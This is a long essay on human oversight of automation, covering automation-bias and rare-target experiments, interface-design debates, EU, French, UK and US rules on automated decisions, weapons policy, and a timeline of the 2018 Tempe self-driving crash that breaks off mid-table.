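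The out-of-the-loop problem does not appear every time a machine takes over a task. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants alternate between 10 minutes of manual control and 10 minutes in which software ran one of three tasks. The participants noticed only 25% to 50% of the deviations in the automated task, depending on the task, but they did not perform significantly worse when they returned to manual control. The groups had only six people each, but the result indicates that people can monitor a machine badly and still be able to take over from it. It also fits Bainbridge's suggestion that regular hands-on control preserves skill.

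### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. An *error of omission* occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. An *error of commission* occurs when a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

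Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

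| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six events it did not flag, while students with the aid missed 41%. The task was within the students' ability, since the unaided group caught nearly all of these events with the same gauges and map. A person's skill at a task can therefore be a poor guide to how often they will catch what a machine misses when they oversee it doing that task.

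The aid still improved overall performance. It added about 11 correct responses on events where it was right and removed about six on events where it was silent or wrong. On these figures it is worth having unless a mistake when the aid is silent or wrong does nearly twice as much harm as a mistake when it is right. An average accuracy score would show the overall improvement but not the large rise in the errors that an overseer is supposed to prevent.

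The students guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain these errors. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task. Warning overseers that a system is fallible may therefore do little, because they can believe the warning and still leave the checking to the machine.

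### Rare targets

People miss rare things even without a machine to rely on, as Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with disks showed in 1969. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect in 2005 using displays that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people stop searching sooner after seeing many empty displays. An overseer who completely distrusts a system could therefore still miss many of its rare faults, because nearly every output is sound.

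In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
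|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

At the lowest frequency, the people who could correct themselves initially missed 27% of the tools, then corrected nearly two-thirds of those misses. An undo button could evidently help people who make quick, repetitive decisions. It would not help if the person never saw the fault or if the system acted irreversibly as soon as the person answered.

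Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would affect radiologists in the same way, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and the participants in the experiment had averaged less than three. They cited a 2003 study that had found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found a large effect, which hasty key presses can hardly explain. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a trade-press summary of their work, specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they saw them in a set where cancer was common.

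Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that experts cannot overcome the effect by trying harder, because people have little voluntary control over how their visual search responds to rarity. The article suggests that the effect may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

An overseer's overall hit rate can also hide very poor detection of particular faults. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items,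 as an overseer does with a new kind of fault, so rarity during the search may not explain the whole gap.

### Expertise, training and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They found that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In their view, the two problems overlap, and both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

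Training can reduce one kind of error, so the claim about training is too strong if it means that training has no effect. Skitka reports a second experiment that tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many events when the aid was silent, probably because silence, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a person no cue to check.

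Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Many oversight policies rely on similar reminders to reviewers to check.

Having a second person did not help either. On average, crews missed 31% of the events that the aid did not flag. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that, so their misses must have coincided. They shared a screen and an aid, and each could assume that the other was watching. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the result applies more to a busy colleague than to a dedicated second reviewer who works alone.

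Alberdi (2009) objects to calling these errors "over-reliance" because the term encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. The rare-target effect, for example, occurs without any reliance on a machine. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which can likewise worsen the problems they are meant to solve. The valve light at Three Mile Island is an example of such a design.

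### What Petrov had

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov judged this to be a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

Petrov was right, but a single correct call is weak evidence of how good an overseer is. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, even though he would miss a real attack.

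Petrov's reasoning is better evidence than the outcome. He looked for evidence beyond the alarm and gave it weight, whereas Skitka's students often failed to use gauges that were perfectly reliable. But Petrov had an alarm to prompt him and minutes to think, while the students had seconds and a joystick to manage.

Time and attention alone would not have been enough. The crew at Three Mile Island had over two hours, and nobody doubted that the situation was serious. But they had no specific training in the danger they faced, and they took a rising water level as a sign that the reactor had too much water. The valve's indicator light depended on the command to close, so it would have looked the same whether or not the valve had closed. Petrov, by contrast, knew what a real attack should look like and could compare the satellite warning with radar, which did not depend on the satellites.

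## Supervision becomes a problem of interface design, 1997 to 2021

Until the 1990s, most people who supervised automation were trained operators of aircraft, reactors or industrial plants. Then designers began to let ordinary office software take some actions without being told to, and its users became supervisors without training. They relied on the screen to show them what the software was doing, so how well they supervised it depended partly on the design of the interface.

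### Direct control or delegation

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated how much initiative software should have. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted users to stay in direct control. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted them to delegate some tasks to software agents, which learn a user's preferences and act on them while the user does something else.

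Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. One of his examples was a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The plot showed strange lines, which the researchers first took for a bug but which turned out to be groups of young people from one county, brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that a person would spot at a glance.

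Maes replied that nobody could lay out the whole World Wide Web on a screen, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. Kasbah, one of the agents from Maes's group, sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out on price until the two months allowed for the sale were almost over. This is supervisory control on a small scale, since the person sets a goal and limits and the machine handles the details. The limits also keep the seller from losing much money if the agent makes a mistake.

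A member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Maes said that it would be very hard to make agents that are always right, so she had chosen problems where errors have minor consequences. Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's work on supervisory control and argued that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even if it would have helped them. The operators at Three Mile Island had done something similar when they cut back the emergency pumps.

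Shneiderman also thought that describing software as "intelligent" or "autonomous" makes people feel less responsible for what it does. Maes agreed that users should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why agents differed from other software in this respect. Responsibility was hard to assign even for Shneiderman's camera. A colleague borrowed it during one of the debates, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on a small area in the centre. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for giving no instructions, the colleague, who pressed the button, and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave no useful feedback.

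By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on a good deal. Maes said that an agent complements a well-designed interface rather than replacing it, and that users must be able to understand the agent and bypass it. But neither had a rule for when an agent should act and when it should check with the user first.

### When software should act, ask or do nothing

Two years later, Eric Horvitz supplied one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His group at Microsoft Research had built LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value for the user. In 2026 Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presented the rule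 to students as the foundational framework for software that takes the initiative.

Suppose that an action is worth +10 if the user wants it and −40 if not. Asking costs 2, for the interruption, and then leads to the right result. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

- Act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- Ask: 10p − 2
- Do nothing: 0

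Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p > 2, which means p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 50p − 40 > 10p − 2, which means p is above 0.95.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −15 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.5 | 7.9 | 0 | Act |

The software should ask for most values of p because an unwanted action does so much harm. If the user could easily undo the action, reducing the harm of an unwanted one from 40 to 5, the software should act once p passed 0.6. LookOut limited the harm from its mistakes in a similar way. When it could not determine the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. If the user ignored a question, it withdrew.

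The rule depends on a good estimate of p, because overconfident software will sometimes act when it should ask. For example, software that puts p at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.85 will act without asking, for an expected value of 2.5, when asking would have an expected value of 6.5.

The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly. If the user approves everything, asking is always worse than acting, because it leads to the same action and its value is 2 lower. At p = 0.5, a question worth 3 with a careful user is worth −17 with one who always clicks yes, and the software would do better to leave that user alone.

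Most users fall somewhere in between. Let h be the share of unwanted actions that the user refuses, and suppose that the user never refuses a wanted one. Asking now beats acting only if

(1 − p) × h × 40 > 2

This is the earlier test for whether review is worthwhile, with no false overrides. The fault rate is 1 − p, and the loss is 40 from a fault and 2 from a review. With a hit rate (h) of 60%, asking is best only when p is between about 0.69 and 0.92, a much narrower range than the 0.2 to 0.95 for a hit rate of 100%. When h is below 25%, asking is not best at any value of p.

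Horvitz treated an unwanted action as worse when the user was concentrating on something else, and LookOut waited longer before interrupting someone who was reading a long message. But his rule applies to each question separately. If a user who has answered 50 questions reads the next one less carefully, each question also makes later ones less useful. This matters a great deal for the permission prompts of today's coding agents.

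### Four stages of automation

Horvitz's three options cover only the moment of action, but software can also shape a decision long before that by choosing what the person sees. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, based on how people process information. A hospital could automate any of them:

| Stage | What the machine does | Hospital example |
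|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters data | Draws attention to abnormal symptoms |
| Information analysis | Combines the data into an assessment | Suggests a diagnosis |
| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends a treatment |
| Action implementation | Carries the action out | Runs an infusion pump |

Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor diagnose and let software choose the treatment. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels from 1978 mainly describe the later stages, so they cannot easily express this difference.

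The model also shows why "a doctor makes the final decision" is an incomplete description of oversight. If software has filtered out the one symptom that points to another disease, the doctor has full authority to change the treatment but no reason to do so.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out what people gain and lose as automation takes over more stages, or more of each stage. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated the rank correlation between automation and performance. It is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

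| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers compared this to felling trees, where a taller tree falls further. The correlations measure how consistent the pattern is, not how large the losses are, because the method used only the order of the conditions and counted statistically insignificant differences as ties.

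The trade-off looked sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and at −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers who worry about takeover to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who make some of the decisions understand the situation better. However, only two of the six experiments measured takeover after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general design rule.

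A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible but wrong recommendation.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Some researchers think that dividing work between people and machines rests on a mistaken assumption. Dekker and Woods (2002) took the title of *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* from the nickname for lists such as Fitts's, "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". These lists assume that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes the job itself, because people adapt their skills and routines to it. Skitka's students, for example, came to rely on their aid to announce events. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

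Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues objected in 2013 that the word "autonomy" covers two different things, a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom to act without permission. A single scale hides the difference between a capable machine with little freedom and an incapable one with a lot, though the second is far more dangerous. They also criticized automation that works without showing people what it is doing, why, or when it will finish, information that an overseer cannot get from the machine's assigned level.

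In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended their approach against critics who had dismissed situation awareness, workload, complacency and trust as "folk models", everyday labels that explain nothing. The three replied that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. This answers the charge that the concepts are unscientific, but it does not establish that a designer can predict operators' performance from a system's level of automation.

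A journal later opened a special issue on human-automation interaction with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber admitted that predictions based on the levels of automation were inconsistent, but he wanted to refine the levels and keep them until someone had a better tool. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that after 65 years of poor predictions, researchers should at least consider giving up the levels.

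Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of Onnasch's 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, more automation had no consistent effect on routine performance, and the three that measured situation awareness found no effect on it. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators on a full simulator understood the situation better with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

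This is a good reason not to apply the student results directly to professionals, but much weaker evidence that professionals take over well, because only one of the four experiments tested performance after a breakdown. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation.

Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite several airlines that gave their pilots a strict hierarchy of levels and later abandoned it, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and no one said they did. The car industry, however, adopted its own six-level scale for automated driving.

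Shneiderman returned to the argument in 2020, objecting that a single scale makes more automation look like less human control. He proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design could score highly on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview, chooses the moment and can delete the result. The camera gives this much control because a bad photograph is obvious and harmless. A person who approves a loan or a medical diagnosis may have as many controls and still be unable to tell a good output from a bad one.

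### Trust that fits the system

Overseers who cannot check every output choose which ones to check based partly on how much they trust the system. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. People who trust a system too much will rely on it when they should not, and people who trust it too little will ignore good advice. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual abilities.

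Lee and See added two requirements. Trust has good *resolution* if it rises and falls with the system's capability, and good *specificity* if it attaches to particular functions or situations instead of the whole system.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans. It is right on 98% of the 900 ordinary scans and 70% of the 100 unusual ones, or about 95% overall. A radiologist who assumes every reading is 95% likely to be right has the correct average but does not know which scans to check. The tool makes 18 mistakes on the ordinary scans and 30 on the unusual ones, so a radiologist who knows about this difference can find over 60% of the mistakes by checking only the unusual scans.

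To help people reach this kind of trust, Lee and See recommended showing them how the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. A record of past performance in similar cases would help the radiologist more than an overall accuracy figure.

Trust is an attitude, though, and does not fully determine whether people check a system's output. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still missed many of the events it left out. Someone with a second task or too little time may rely on a system they do not particularly trust. Better-calibrated trust is therefore unlikely to be enough if the overseer's workload stays the same.

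### Explanations

Explanations might solve this problem if they let people accept an AI system's advice when its reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in 2021. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, getting a little over four-fifths of the reviews and about two-thirds of the logic questions right. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

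People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they shifted people's response bias without making wrong answers easier to recognise.

Such a change can improve average accuracy and still weaken oversight. Suppose that an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and that people who reject a wrong answer always replace it with the right one. Without explanations, they reject 50 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, so 140 final answers are wrong. With explanations, they reject 40 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so 105 are wrong. Errors fall overall, but reviewers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which makes the outcome worse if those mistakes are the dangerous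 ones.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of using the explanation, and the money they could earn by being right. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A highlighted path through a difficult maze is quick to verify, but checking a written defence of a diagnosis may take as much expertise as making the diagnosis.

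Chatbots can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give readers a way to judge an answer besides how convincing it sounds. But sources help only if they are relevant and readers open them, and not every incorrect answer contains a contradiction.

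### Making people think first

Another remedy is to make people think before they can follow an AI's suggestion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions of this remedy with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third group saw it only if they asked.

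These prompts reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to discard the most effective ones. The prompts mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who may not be the reviewers most in need of help.

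Asking people for an initial answer gets them to look at the evidence before the machine's advice can steer them, and any disagreement between their answer and the machine's then serves as a warning. But it requires them to do the whole task, which removes most of the saving from automation, so organisations could reserve it for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It also cannot help when people are unable to form a useful answer of their own.

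In 2025, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on a language model's advice. They had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures. One version warned that the model could be wrong, another highlighted the uncertain parts of its answer, and a third gave the reasoning but left people to draw the conclusion. The interventions reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject good advice, so they generally failed to make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. In some conditions, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reliably identify the decisions that need a second look.

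## Laws begin to require a human decision-maker, 1978 to 2026

While psychologists were measuring how often people miss a machine's mistakes, European lawmakers were asking whether a machine may judge a person at all. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data-protection law of January 1978. The first article of its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

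Article 2 is stricter for courts than for public authorities and companies. A judge who assesses someone's behaviour may not base the decision on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. A public authority or a company may use such a profile, but not as the only basis for its decision. Article 3 lets people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The rules apply even if the automated result is correct, so a court may not base a prison sentence on a profile even when it is accurate.

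As well as relying on individual decision-makers, the 1978 law created a 17-member commission, the CNIL. Public bodies generally needed its opinion before they could process personal data automatically. A ministry could override an unfavourable opinion only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. This is institutional oversight, a review of whether and how an organisation may use a system, and it took place before the system was used to judge anyone. The oversight had gaps. If the commission did not reply within two months, or four with an extension, its opinion counted as favourable, and private companies usually only had to file a declaration.

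When France adapted its law to new EU rules in 2018, a committee of the National Assembly adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which repeated the stricter rule for judges in updated wording.

### What "solely" automated means in EU law

The EU's rule was closer to the weaker French rule, which covered authorities and companies. In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, worried that powerful institutions would make decisions about people based solely on their "data shadow" and leave them no way to influence the outcome. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive therefore gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. National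 laws could allow exceptions, for example for a contract if the person could give their point of view.

In a 1992 memorandum on the draft directive, the Commission warned that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". That is a fair description of automation bias, written seven years before Skitka and colleagues published their experiment. Yet Article 15, read literally, no longer applied once a person took part in the decision, so it did little about this danger.

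The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It permits them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop.

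A person can therefore enter the process at two points. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on the UK's version of these rules, explains that human review first helps to determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and is then also something the organisation has to provide. Organisations thus have an incentive to have a person review a decision before it is made, because doing so may take the decision outside Article 22 altogether. The person affected then loses the article's right to human intervention afterwards. The easiest way to comply is to use a reviewer who does almost nothing, so the value of the rule depends on whether courts and regulators can recognise such a reviewer.

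### Testing for token review

In guidelines first issued in 2017, EU data-protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a computer's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

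Four Uber drivers brought such a test before the Dutch courts after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made the decisions, because Uber said two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

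Uber lost because it could not prove that the review was meaningful. Placing the burden of proof on Uber matters because a dismissed driver cannot know what a reviewer looked at. Drivers still need records to bring a case. In a related case, six drivers used their GDPR right of access to ask how Uber's systems matched, priced and rated them, and the same appeal court ordered Uber and its rival Ola to disclose personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

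The EU Court of Justice faced a different problem in December 2023, because the software and the human decision-maker belonged to different companies. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's step had counted, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one.

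In the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the score is part of information analysis, and the bank's refusal is part of decision selection. The court thus recognised that software can settle a matter well before a person formally decides it.

How often people follow the software is nevertheless a poor measure of whether they check it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 automated refusals are wrong. A perfect reviewer overturns those 10 and agrees with the software 99% of the time. A reviewer who overturns 10 refusals at random also agrees 99% of the time, but has only about a 10% chance of catching any of the wrong ones. A reviewer who approves every refusal agrees 100% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 99% in a small sample. To tell these reviewers apart, a court would need to know which refusals were wrong, and neither the Amsterdam test nor the *SCHUFA* test requires that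 information.

### Britain redefines the rule and the EU debates it

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that does.

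The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also gives organisations more legal grounds for making solely automated decisions, according to the National Law Review, although stricter rules remain for special categories of data, such as health records. Parliament therefore clarified what counts as human involvement but required it beforehand for fewer decisions. People can still ask for human intervention after a significant automated decision, but this helps only those who ask. Much of the harm from Michigan's MIDAS system fell on people who never responded to its accusations. Most of the Act's key data-protection provisions had taken effect by February 2026.

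The EU had not amended Article 22 by early December 2026, though a proposal was under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

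National governments resisted part of this change. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition. But the Council's May compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), makes it easier to claim that a contract requires automation, because a person's ability to make the decision would not prevent a company from leaving it to software.

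Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed change to the Uber case. At present, as Turki explains, a court judging whether automation was necessary can consider whether a human alternative would have worked equally well. Under the amendment, Uber could have argued that its contract with drivers required automated fraud detection even if staff could have done the job. The drivers might then have lost even though the court found the human review inadequate.

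The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final law cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected that to happen in February.

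### A risk score in an American courtroom

American courts faced a similar question under the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned its high-risk rating when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that he was being judged by other people's records.

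The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding the score acceptable because it was one consideration among several and the judge remained free to disagree with it. Under the ruling, a judge may not use such a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required a written warning with each score, explaining, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as too risky.

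France's 1978 rule leaves judges much less room to use a score like this. The Wisconsin court instead relied on judges to limit the score's influence, and accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without it. The trial judge may have been right, but people can't reliably tell how much a machine has influenced them. The court's written warning may not help much, since reminders to verify a machine's advice made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's study. Judges have more time than those students did, but the court cited no evidence that its warning would work.

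### Human control of weapons

Military policy has used similar language for decisions to kill. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, because a commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

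In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for a stricter standard, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It later argued that a person who presses a fire button when a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control. European regulators rejected token human review of automated decisions about loans and dismissals for much the same reason. "Meaningful" has been hard to define, and governments that accept the phrase can still disagree about which weapons meet the standard.

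In November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons. The 128 states parties to the convention under which they met could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the text and left open whether any future rules would be binding.

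### Authority without a measure of performance

All these rules assume that a person with the authority to decide will use it well. Giving someone that authority may be most of what it takes to respect people's dignity, but it does much less to prevent errors.

None of these laws and rulings sets a minimum hit rate or requires organisations to measure their hit rate. The Pentagon directive comes closest, because it requires realistic testing of weapons and training for their operators. The Commission's 1992 memorandum shows that at least some drafters recognised the risk that people would defer to a computer, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act later named automation bias. But the legal tests for meaningful review concern the reviewer's powers, competence and information, and a reviewer can have all of these and still miss a great deal, as Skitka's students did.

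## The Tempe crash and the blame placed on the operator, 2018 to 2025

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. She was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove itself and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had the authority, training and information that legal tests for meaningful review require. She could brake or steer at any moment, had completed a three-week course, and had travelled the same route in self-driving mode 73 times.

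### The last 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car averaged about 43 mph over those seconds, so it was about 108 metres away when it detected her, and full braking would have stopped it in a little over 20 metres.

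| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It switches back to "unknown object", now partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round it |
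| 1.2 | It switches back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
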